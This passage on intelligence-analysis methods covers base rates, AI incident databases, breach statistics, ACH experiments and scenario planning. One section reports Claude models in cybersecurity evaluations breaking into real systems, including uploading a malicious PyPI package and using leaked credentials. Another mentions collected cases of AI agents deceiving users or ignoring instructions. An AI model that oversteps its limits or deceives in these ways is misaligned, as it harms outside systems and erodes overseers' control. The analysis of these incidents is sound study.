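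Whether a 16 per cent chance of a real attack justifies a response depends on what the response costs. If a review costs €10,000 and catching a real attack early saves €1 million, 116 reviews cost €1.16 million and save €18 million. If each alarm instead shuts down a hospital's network at a cost of €500,000, the 116 shutdowns cost €58 million and save the same €18 million. An indicator should therefore usually trigger a review, and any decision about drastic action should come after it.

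For AI risks, analysts seldom know the two error rates. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe the same difficulty with wars and coups. These events are rare and can have random triggers, and researchers have not recorded their warning signs systematically.

### How well scanning has worked

Conservation science has one of the few long-running horizon scans that researchers have checked against later events. In 2009 William Sutherland and colleagues had specialists nominate little-known issues that might affect biodiversity, and the group chose 15. *Ten Years On* (2019) reported that five had become widely important, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had had moderate effects, one had had a small effect and three had not emerged. Eleven of the 15 therefore had at least a moderate effect, a good result for issues that few people were discussing in 2009. But Sutherland led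 both the scan and the review, and the hit rate doesn't count important developments that the scanners missed.

Forecast accuracy can also depend heavily on the field. Richard Albright (2002) examined a list of 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had described in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Reviewers judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. A good record in one field is therefore weak evidence that the same people will forecast well in another.

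Fixed lists of indicators are easier to test because the analyst can run them on past data. Jack Goldstone and colleagues (2010) used a handful of indicators to build a model that distinguished countries heading for serious political instability from stable ones, two years ahead, with over 80 per cent accuracy. Even a model this accurate produces many false alarms. If such crises began in 2 per cent of countries and the model classified 80 per cent of each group correctly, a country it flagged would have less than an 8 per cent chance of a crisis.

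None of these studies is about harm from AI, and nobody can yet give a comparable hit rate for AI risk scanning. Measuring one will require keeping today's lists unchanged and scoring them later.

### Collections of AI incidents

Analysts can use several public collections to count harms that have already happened. The best documented is the AI Incident Database, which human editors compile from published reports. According to Atherton (2026), one of its editors, they added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and the numbering reached 1,618. The true total may differ slightly, because editors retire a number when they merge two records of the same event.

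In their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), Atherton and McGregor define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster using a cloned voice, that counts as near harm because someone outside the system intervened. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't count, and neither does a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on. The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

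The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor that sorts news stories into incidents, hazards and complementary information, and publishes an AI-generated reason for each label. In one entry, a fraudster tried to deceive an elderly man with a fake image. Somebody stopped the scam, but the monitor labelled it an incident because AI played a direct role in the attempt. That label looks wrong, because the OECD defines an incident as an event that leads to harm and a hazard as one that plausibly could. A user who counts incidents without reading the reasons would not notice the discrepancy.

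Researchers at MIT run the AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity. This makes the entries easier to compare, but because both sources contain the same incidents, a rise in the tracker doesn't independently confirm a rise in the database.

A newer kind of collection covers misbehaviour by the models themselves. In March 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reported finding nearly 700 cases of apparent scheming, such as ignoring instructions or deceiving users, in transcripts posted on the social network X over about six months. Monthly cases rose roughly fivefold in that time. But more people were also giving AI agents real tasks, and users post transcripts that surprise them, so the increase doesn't show how much more often a typical agent misbehaves.

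Editorial practices also affect the counts. Atherton warns that entries lag behind events by varying amounts and that systematic searches create clusters, such as the reports from Kosovo in the summer 2026 batch. Our World in Data also warns, in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), that figures for past years keep changing as editors add old cases. Version 2 of the guide, from October 2026, expanded the vocabulary for AI agents, so a later rise in entries about agents may partly reflect the new labels.

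Duplicates are a smaller problem, because editors attach every report about an event to a single record. But the guide lets them keep one record for a whole campaign and others for individual attacks within it, so someone who adds up all the records could count the same harm twice.

Media attention can distort incident counts in either direction. When AI is in the news, journalists report minor cases they would once have ignored. If AI fraud becomes routine, they may stop reporting it, and the count could fall while the harm grows. New laws can also raise a count even if nothing else changes. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state from 2026, so a rise in the first years may only show that companies are learning to comply.

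*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) concludes from more than 750 incidents that some uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable. Incident collections are therefore most useful for showing that a kind of harm has occurred and how it came about, and are much weaker evidence of how often it occurs.

### Japan's breach reports of October 2026

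Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The monthly figures come from its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a short summary of recent trends.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Breaches affecting over 1 million people |
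|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the spring rate and five times September's. An analyst who had planned to start a review when monthly reports reached 50 per cent above the spring average, or about 257, would have started one after September. The threshold needs to be written down beforehand because a suitable level is easy to pick once the whole table is visible.

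A new reporting duty can't explain the jump, because Japan made breach reports compulsory in 2022. Publicity may explain some of it. On 7 October the Personal Information Protection Commission issued a public alert about large leaks, and within days the ruling party was warning of "a state of emergency in cyber space", according to Stanciuc's *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (2026). Companies that searched their systems after the alert may have found older break-ins. They must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), and the Commission groups reports by the month it received them, so the older break-ins would all appear under October.

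The Commission also notes that a contractor and its client may both report the same event. This could greatly inflate the count. According to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), an attack on a single Japanese service, KARTE, on 13 November led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company had filed a report, that attack would have produced more reports than the Commission received from April to mid-October.

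Even so, much of the increase appears to be real. Those 16 days had more breaches affecting over a million people than the previous six months combined, and large companies already had to report such breaches. A private survey by MM Research Institute found that breaches at cloud service providers rose from fewer than 10 a month before the autumn to 52 in November. It counted 237 breaches of all kinds that month, so it can't have counted each of KARTE's affected customers separately. ScanNetSecurity reported in November 2026 that another research firm, Tokyo Shoko Research, had found a record number of leaks and losses disclosed by listed companies and their subsidiaries between January and October. Publicity could have affected that count too, but the count doesn't depend on reports to the regulator.

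Some errors instead make the count too low. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) suggests that the true scale could be larger because the Commission's figures leave out finance and telecommunications firms. The 260 million in the headline is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once.

The figures are far less informative about AI. The Commission's table has no column for the attackers' tools. *Double Trouble* describes many of the breaches only as "thought" to involve AI, and ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office called the use of AI a possibility. A wave of attacks through a few shared cloud services could produce a similar table with or without AI. A sudden rise across many companies is somewhat more likely if attackers have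 a cheap new tool, so the likelihood ratio is probably above 1, but we can't tell how far above from the count alone.

### The UK agency's statement

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had more direct evidence of AI use, though it published no count. On 3 November 2026 it warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Officials pointed to the number of software flaws developers were finding, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

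The number of flaws found is an ambiguous indicator because it could precede either a rise or a fall in attacks. It shows that AI can find weaknesses quickly, an ability attackers could use. But once a developer fixes a flaw and users install the update, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw against them.

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three NCSC specialists reported on 24 November that the agency had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Reports may have taken weeks to reach the agency, or the two statements may have measured different things, since an attacker can use AI without exploiting a newly found flaw. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) gives no figures for the rise, so a reader can't tell whether attacks went from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 1,000.

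The specialists did name the tools, software frameworks that let AI agents search for weaknesses and break in. Security teams built such frameworks to test their own defences, and attackers now use them too. One called Artex was attracting the most attention. The frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, so defenders can detect them easily. This makes the attribution to AI more convincing than in Japan, but it also means the agency may be missing attackers whose tools are less conspicuous.

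According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In the ransomware model from the first section, this would mainly raise the frequency of attacks, and perhaps their success rate. It also makes such attacks hard to classify for the AI Incident Database, whose editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without AI, since a skilled gang might have broken into one particular hospital anyway, but not into fifty in the same week.

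Investigators could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of breaches and checking each one for traces of the known frameworks. The share with traces would be a minimum estimate of AI's involvement, since the check would miss tools that leave fewer traces. Repeating the process every few months with the same rules would show whether that share was rising.

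## Testing rival explanations in an evidence matrix

The same signals often fit several explanations. A jump in breach reports could come from criminals with new AI tools, from an attack on one shared supplier, or from companies searching harder for old break-ins. Analysts can use Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to look for the explanation with the least evidence against it.

Heuer designed ACH because he thought analysts usually pick the answer they already suspect and then check whether the evidence supports it. This check is too easy to pass, since much of the evidence for a favourite explanation also fits its rivals.

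### The eight steps

Heuer sets out the procedure in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, judging how consistent that item is with each hypothesis.
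4. Reword the hypotheses where necessary, and move evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart to a separate list.
5. Work down each column and rank the hypotheses, trying to disprove them rather than prove them.
6. Find the few items that decide the ranking, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the favourite.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

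Heuer considers the third step the most important. He compares weak evidence to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. A high temperature has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for any two illnesses that cause fever. Analysts who fill in the table often discover that most of their evidence is weak in this way and that their view depends on two or three items.

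Heuer also warns against rejecting a hypothesis because nothing supports it yet. In 1998 American agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer argues that analysts using ACH would have listed the possibility that India was hiding its preparations, and would then have had to ask whether they could expect to see evidence of a well-hidden test. The advice is good, but he was writing after the event, so the case can't show that ACH would have changed the forecast.

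### Counting only the minuses

In the usual version of ACH, analysts rate each item from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and then add up only the negative ratings. Mandel and colleagues use a small example to show what can go wrong.

| Evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 |
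| ACH score | −2 | −1 |

B wins, although four of the five items strongly support A and hardly anything supports B. Suppose each of the first four items is only twice as probable under A as under B. If the items are independent, together they multiply the odds in favour of A by 16. To outweigh them, the fifth item would have to be more than 16 times as probable under B as under A, and the ratings −2 and −1 give no reason to think it is.

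Under the ACH instructions, the analyst rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, and an item can fit A very well while having no obvious bearing on B. The analyst can therefore follow the instructions and still produce this table, though a defender of ACH could say it was filled in badly because evidence that favours A so clearly should count against B.

The rule resembles Karl Popper's account of science, in which a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Mandel and colleagues point out that this works for universal claims, whereas intelligence analysts usually ask about particular events, which one piece of evidence can seldom rule out. Heuer was right that a long list of supporting facts proves little if the facts fit every hypothesis equally well. Likelihood ratios already discount such facts, while still counting supporting evidence that fits one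 hypothesis better than the others.

A second problem is that analysts who agree about the evidence can rank the hypotheses differently because they use the scale differently. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against A and three count more strongly against B. All three score A at −5. The first uses −2 freely and scores B at −6, which puts A ahead. The second scores B at −5, which makes a tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases and scores B at −3, which puts B ahead.

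Heuer called the count of minuses a rough ranking and wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He also suggested that analysts could sometimes replace the ratings with probabilities, by asking how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. An analyst who also had base rates could then apply Bayes' rule. Later versions of ACH made the count more mechanical, and software from the Palo Alto Research Center adds up the minuses automatically.

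### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on a problem with a calculable answer. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, who averaged 14 months' experience, to two groups of 25. One group had just been trained in ACH and had to follow its eight steps. The control group had not yet been trained in ACH and could use any approach.

The analysts read about a man detained in an invented region with four tribes, Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo. They had to judge the probability that he belonged to each. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe, such as being under 40 or speaking a particular language. They knew the man had six of the traits and lacked the other six.

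To find the answer, one multiplies each tribe's share of the population by the probability that a member would match the man on every trait. For example, 90 per cent of the Acanda practise a religion and the man does not, so that trait contributes a factor of 10 per cent. The calculation assumes that the traits are independent within each tribe.

| Tribe | Share of population | Members matching on all 12 traits, per million | Share × matches | Probability |
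|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 9.3 | 0.46 | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 4.1 | 0.82 | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 8.5 | 2.56 | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 3.8 | 1.71 | 31% |

The last column shows each product divided by the total, 5.56. The man is most likely a Conda, but an analyst needs both the population shares and the traits to see it. An analyst who looked only at the shares would choose Dengo, and one who multiplied out the traits correctly but forgot the shares would choose Acanda, the least likely tribe.

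Adding up the minuses doesn't distinguish the four tribes. If an analyst rates a trait −2 when only a tenth of a tribe matches the man on it, −1 when a quarter does, and gives no minus when the match is more common, all four tribes score −7.

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined the written work of the same 50 analysts. Some of their counts exclude analysts whose notes were too sparse to classify.

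| Result | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equal | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on key items | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Chose Conda as the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

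Neither group did well. Random numbers would have been wrong by 33 points on average, and random guessing would have picked Conda a quarter of the time. The ACH group was slightly less accurate, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in so small a sample. A randomly chosen analyst from the ACH group would be less accurate than one from the other group about 62 per cent of the time. The difference in the use of population shares is much harder to attribute to chance, and one would expect it from a procedure with no step for base rates.

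Most of the ACH group did not follow the scoring rule. Only five of the 25 relied on the minuses alone, while 19 combined evidence for and against each tribe, as most of the control group did. The experiment therefore tested ACH as newly trained analysts use it, and analysts who followed the rule strictly might have done better or worse. Organisations change the procedure too. Dhami and colleagues note that in a British defence handbook's version of ACH, analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up all the scores, which is a different method.

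Supporters of ACH can also object that real problems don't come with exact percentages and a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues reply that a technique that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. That reply is reasonable for the scoring, but less convincing for the first step, listing the hypotheses. ACH might help people think of an explanation they would otherwise miss, and this experiment couldn't test that because it supplied all four hypotheses.

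### Making probabilities consistent

The average totals of 154 and 177 per cent reflect the unpacking effect. Mandel and colleagues corrected the answers after the analysts had finished, by replacing each person's four probabilities with the closest set that added up to 100 per cent. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent total 120. Taking 5 points off each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25, the closest set that totals 100.

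This correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15 and almost eliminated the gap between the two groups. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error further, to 9 points, 61 per cent below the original. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts. A simpler correction, dividing each answer by the person's total, worked slightly better than the first, with an error of 13 points before averaging.

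The 61 per cent is less impressive when compared with two simple alternatives. Someone who ignored all the information and answered 25 per cent for each tribe would have been wrong by about 13 points on average, and someone who copied the population shares by about 10. The two corrections therefore turned answers that were worse than an even split into answers about as good as the population shares.

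Averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because it pulls extreme numbers towards the middle. But it improved the ranking of the tribes only for real analysts' answers, so their judgments contained some information that averaging brought out.

Agencies could easily use these corrections, since they require no training and no change in how analysts work. However, they need several people to give numerical probabilities for the same complete set of hypotheses. Probabilities can also be consistent but inaccurate. For example, 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent add up to 100 even if the 97 is given to the wrong tribe.

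### The other experiments

In *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), John Wilcox and David Mandel found six experiments on ACH, described in seven articles, two of which cover the same 50 analysts. They concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgments and may even make them worse, though parts of it might help. They advised intelligence organisations not to make ACH compulsory. Mandel had helped to run three of the six experiments, so the review was not independent of the research it assessed. The other three, run by separate teams, gave ACH little more support.

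The earliest of these was *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), later published in a journal in 2008 with team member Paul Lehner as lead author. The researchers gave 24 employees of a research company 60 items of evidence about an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The three possible causes were a loading machine that rammed the explosive powder too hard, a spark of static electricity, and a bomb planted by a member of the gun crew. Half the participants used ACH. All of them received the evidence in four batches and stated their confidence in each cause after each batch.

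The researchers then checked whether people who favoured a cause rated later evidence as more supportive of it. They measured this with a correlation, where 0 means no such tendency and 1 means the strongest possible.

| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as intelligence analysts | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Experience as intelligence analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
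| Everyone | 0.28 (12 people) | 0.36 (12 people) |

The large difference in the first row is the main evidence that ACH helps novices. It comes from 12 people, and the researchers hadn't recruited participants for that comparison. Cheikes and colleagues found no benefit for experienced analysts, and no sign that ACH made people more willing to abandon the cause they first chose. They couldn't measure accuracy because nobody has conclusively established why the gun exploded.

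Martha Whitesmith (2019) also tested ACH on an intelligence scenario. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence in her test.

Enide Maegherman and colleagues (2020) had 191 law students investigate a suspect who appeared to be guilty. Students with and without ACH training both asked more questions that could clear the suspect than confirm guilt, and the two groups ended with similar views of how likely the suspect was to be guilty. Only about a third of the students trained in ACH said they had used the table.

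If people already look for evidence against their first idea, ACH has little bias to correct. Later research on 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets also suggests that confirmation bias was not their main problem. Researchers gave them completed tables of evidence and inferred from their choices how they had weighed it. Forty-one combined the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 12 relied only on the supporting evidence, and nine relied only on the evidence against, as ACH recommends. When the researchers changed how credible the items were, 98 per cent of those who used both kinds of evidence changed their answer accordingly, compared with a third of those who used only the evidence against. However, nine people are too few to support firm conclusions about the ACH rule.

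The table's layout may also matter. In a test with 161 students and staff at a British university, participants were less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone when the hypotheses ran down the side and the evidence across the top, but Heuer's layout did not have this effect.

The two remaining experiments tested whether ACH makes probabilities more consistent. In Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), people estimated the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using ACH, and their estimates were less consistent afterwards. Participants also tended to score two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and pointing out the overlap made this worse. An analyst would make the same mistake by counting a gang's second message in flawless Finnish as new evidence that the gang used a language model.

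Karvetski and Mandel responded to the criticism that earlier tasks used unrealistically exact evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence was a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants rated for reliability. The ACH group did no better than the control group on any of the researchers' tests. Some cases were mirror images of each other, so a consistent person would have given matching answers. The ACH group's answers to these pairs differed by an average of 22 points, compared with 18 for the control group, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

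Participants using ACH also gave weight to worthless evidence. An informant they considered no better than a coin toss still affected their ratings about a third as much as one they considered certain to be right. But these participants were not analysts, and their ACH training consisted of a single slide and some instructions along the way. The experiment is therefore better evidence about using ACH with minimal training than about using it after extended training.

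### What ACH may still be good for

Analysts using ACH were much better at recognising which evidence was useful. In the tribe experiment, Mandel and colleagues compared analysts' ratings of each trait's usefulness with how much the trait actually improved the chance of choosing the right tribe. The correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the control group. Working along the rows of the matrix apparently taught people to ask whether each item of evidence helped distinguish between the hypotheses.

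In the control group, people who recognised the useful traits also gave more accurate probabilities. In the group using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), recognising those traits had almost no connection with accuracy. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH helps analysts examine the evidence but gives them a poor rule for combining it. If so, agencies could keep the matrix and replace the scoring rule.

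The table also leaves an audit trail, but the trail is useful only if the table reflects how the analyst reached the conclusion. Dhami and colleagues found that the final answer matched the analyst's own table in 16 of 25 cases in the ACH group. In the other nine, a reviewer would have been checking reasoning that did not lead to the stated answer. Heuer's remedy is to add whatever is missing until the table and the conclusion agree. That can make the record more complete, but it also lets analysts adjust the table to fit a conclusion they have already reached.

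### Why Claude models entered real systems

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

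Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the break-ins mainly to the models' false but arguably reasonable belief that the real systems were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised its explanation. It now said that the models' reasoning had been biased, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they had been reckless about possible harm.

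The incidents need separate tables because the models behaved differently. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its access credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Three explanations are worth comparing:

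- **Honest mistake:** the model weighed the evidence fairly and wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated.
- **Biased reasoning:** the drive to complete the task distorted how the model interpreted the evidence, and it gave too little weight to possible harm.
- **Separate goal:** the model was pursuing something other than its assigned task.

The configuration error doesn't belong in this list. The model could not have reached PyPI without it, so it is part of all three explanations. The hypotheses in an ACH table must be mutually exclusive, but "operational failure" and "biased reasoning" can both be true.

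The July explanation relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, in which it repeatedly called the internet a simulation. All three hypotheses predict such statements, so the statements do little to distinguish between them. An analyst using ACH would probably have noticed this at the third step. Anthropic later accepted that it should not have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

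Researchers collected more useful evidence for the September assessment. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each system response from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be real. During the incident, the model's reasoning had treated 1 per cent as real and 72 per cent as simulated, and did not address the question for the rest. The comparison is not entirely fair, because only the copies were asked directly. Even so, the copies judged at most 21 per cent of the responses to be simulated, far below the 72 per cent during the incident.

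The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. Just before the model committed to the upload, they added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. When they instead inserted a plain statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. They found no attempt at concealment and no sign of a goal beyond the task.

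The evidence in the table below comes from Anthropic, but the ratings and percentages are invented for illustration. Each cell gives an ACH rating, followed by the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true.

| Evidence | Honest mistake | Biased reasoning | Separate goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning calls the internet simulated | 1; 90% | 1; 90% | 1; 90% |
| Separate copies judge most responses to be real | −2; 10% | 2; 70% | 1; 50% |
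| Signs of a real system change statements but not actions | −2; 10% | 1; 60% | 2; 80% |
| A plain statement stops the original upload | 2; 90% | −1; 40% | −2; 10% |
| No concealment or other goal found | 2; 90% | 2; 90% | −2; 20% |
| ACH score | −4 | −1 | −4 |
| Percentages multiplied together | 0.7% | 13.6% | 0.7% |

Both methods favour the biased-reasoning explanation. With these numbers, the evidence as a whole is about 19 times as probable under biased reasoning as under either alternative. ACH gives no such figure, and the difference between its scores of −1 and −4 doesn't show whether the case is strong or weak.

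The methods differ more once base rates are included. Suppose that before seeing this evidence an analyst thought an honest mistake 60 per cent likely, biased reasoning 35 per cent and a separate goal 5 per cent. Bayes' rule updates these to about 8, 91 and 1 per cent. An honest mistake is about 12 times as likely as a separate goal, although ACH scores them equally. This matters because a company would respond very differently to a model that misjudges its surroundings than to one with its own aims.

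The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, which is doubtful because the second and third rows both measure how the model handles signs that it is on the real internet. If the third row adds nothing once the second is known, the analyst should leave it out. The probability of an honest mistake then rises from 8 to about 35 per cent, and that of biased reasoning falls to about 64 per cent. The correct figures probably lie between the two results. Neither method settles how much the rows overlap, but comparing the percentages shows how much the answer depends on that overlap.

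Heuer's sixth step, checking the items that decide the conclusion, would have been useful for another of the incidents. In July Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged when an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company. But when researchers later replayed the incident from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays, so the original stop may have been luck. The table would need a further hypothesis for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was a permitted target because it shared the name of the fictional one.

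The evidence is also limited because Anthropic was investigating its own product and relied heavily on language models to classify the results, without being able to check every classification by hand. It has agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to staff and further transcripts for an independent investigation.

Anthropic also rebuilt the PyPI scenario as a simulation to test newer models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. An honest model and a biased one could both have reached that conclusion, so the result does little to show which explanation fits the newer models.

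## Building scenarios

Analysts mostly use ACH to explain past events, such as a break-in. They can write scenarios for events that haven't happened yet.

People write scenarios to find possibilities they have overlooked, to test a plan against several futures, or to forecast. A scenario that works well for one purpose can work badly for another. A hospital can learn a lot by practising for a total loss of its computers, even if such a loss is very unlikely, but the same scenario would be badly misleading as a forecast. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, classify scenario analysis as a technique for identifying risks and leave estimating likelihoods to other techniques, such as formal surveys of experts.

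### Two uncertainties, four futures

The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous in the 1970s. In a common version, planners cross two uncertainties to get four futures.

Scenario planning begins with a decision and a date. Suppose a health ministry must decide how to protect its hospitals from ransomware until 2030. Planners list what could affect the result, such as the price of AI attack tools, the age of hospital computers and the rules on paying ransoms. They set aside anything that will be much the same in every future, such as hospitals' dependence on computers. From the rest they choose two factors that matter a great deal, are hard to predict and don't simply rise and fall together. They give each factor two contrasting values and write a short account of each of the four combinations.

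| | Hospitals install security updates within days | Hospitals take months |
|---|---|---|
| Few gangs get strong AI attack tools | Quiet: attacks stay near today's level | Exposed: old flaws stay open, but few gangs exploit them |
| Most gangs get them | Hurried: most attacks fail, but rushed updates crash some equipment | Overrun: many hospitals lose their systems in the same week |

Writing out the Hurried future shows that wards may close even when hospitals keep attackers out, because a rushed update can disable a scanner as thoroughly as ransomware does. A ministry thinking only about criminals could easily miss this problem.

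The ministry can also use the grid to test its plans. Suppose it is considering two measures that each cost €20 million a year. A national team would install updates for the slow hospitals, making them as safe as the fast ones. Drills in working without computers would halve the damage in every future. These invented figures show the total yearly cost, including the measures, in millions of euros.

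| Future | Neither | Update team | Drills | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 20 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Exposed | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Hurried | 100 | 120 | 70 | 90 |
| Overrun | 500 | 120 | 270 | 90 |

In any future, doing both costs at most €30 million more than the best choice for that future. Every other option could be at least €50 million worse than the best choice. The ministry can learn this without assigning probabilities to the futures.

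The decision still depends on probabilities. If Quiet and Overrun were the only possible futures, doing both would beat doing nothing on average only if the chance of Overrun were above about 7 per cent. Planners who never discuss likelihood can end up paying to insure against anything they can imagine.

The grid has other limits. The four futures aren't equally likely, although the layout suggests they are. The two factors may also be linked, since hospitals would probably install updates faster after a few disasters. And the grid leaves out attacks on a single supplier that many hospitals share, like the attack on KARTE in Japan.

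### Combining many factors

Morphological analysis can handle more factors. Planners list the possible states of each one, generate every combination and remove the combinations that are inconsistent.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, began *Advanced AI Possible Futures* with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. It cut these to nine by dropping factors that were mainly causes or effects of others, such as job losses, which depend largely on how well AI systems can work on their own. Each remaining factor had a definition and a yes-or-no value. For example, "Clear front-runner" meant that one developer was at least a year ahead of its competitors. Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

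The staff then looked for inconsistent pairs and triplets of values. They ruled out a state-backed AI race between the United States and China in any world where AI couldn't speed up AI research at least threefold, reasoning that governments wouldn't make AI a national security priority without that ability. This rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. It is debatable, because governments might start a race in the hope of reaching that ability first.

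CFG removed other combinations for reasons unrelated to whether they could happen. For example, it left out futures with powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, but no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. CFG selected the remaining scenarios as futures worth planning for and deliberately gave no likelihoods, so readers can't infer the probability of a bad ending from the number of scenarios that end badly.

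The staff grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, wrote them out year by year and sought comments from 20 outside experts. The first draft assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict. In response to the comments, the staff added a second ending in which the rivals settle into a long stand-off. Two of the experts, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, were also writing *AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, so agreement between the two projects is weaker evidence than agreement between independent projects would be.

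According to CFG, the UK government used the same method to build its scenarios for AI in 2030. The five scenarios include an AI "Wild West" with widespread misuse and one in which AI disappoints.

Convergence Analysis, a research group with an AI scenario planning programme, recommends scenarios because forecasts about AI have a poor record. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters did only slightly better than chance. In a later tournament on threats to human survival, skilled forecasters and subject experts debated the risk from AI for months without moving closer to agreement. The group wants planners to use scenarios alongside forecasts, not in place of them. If a policy works in some futures and fails in others, planners know to ask forecasters how likely those futures are.

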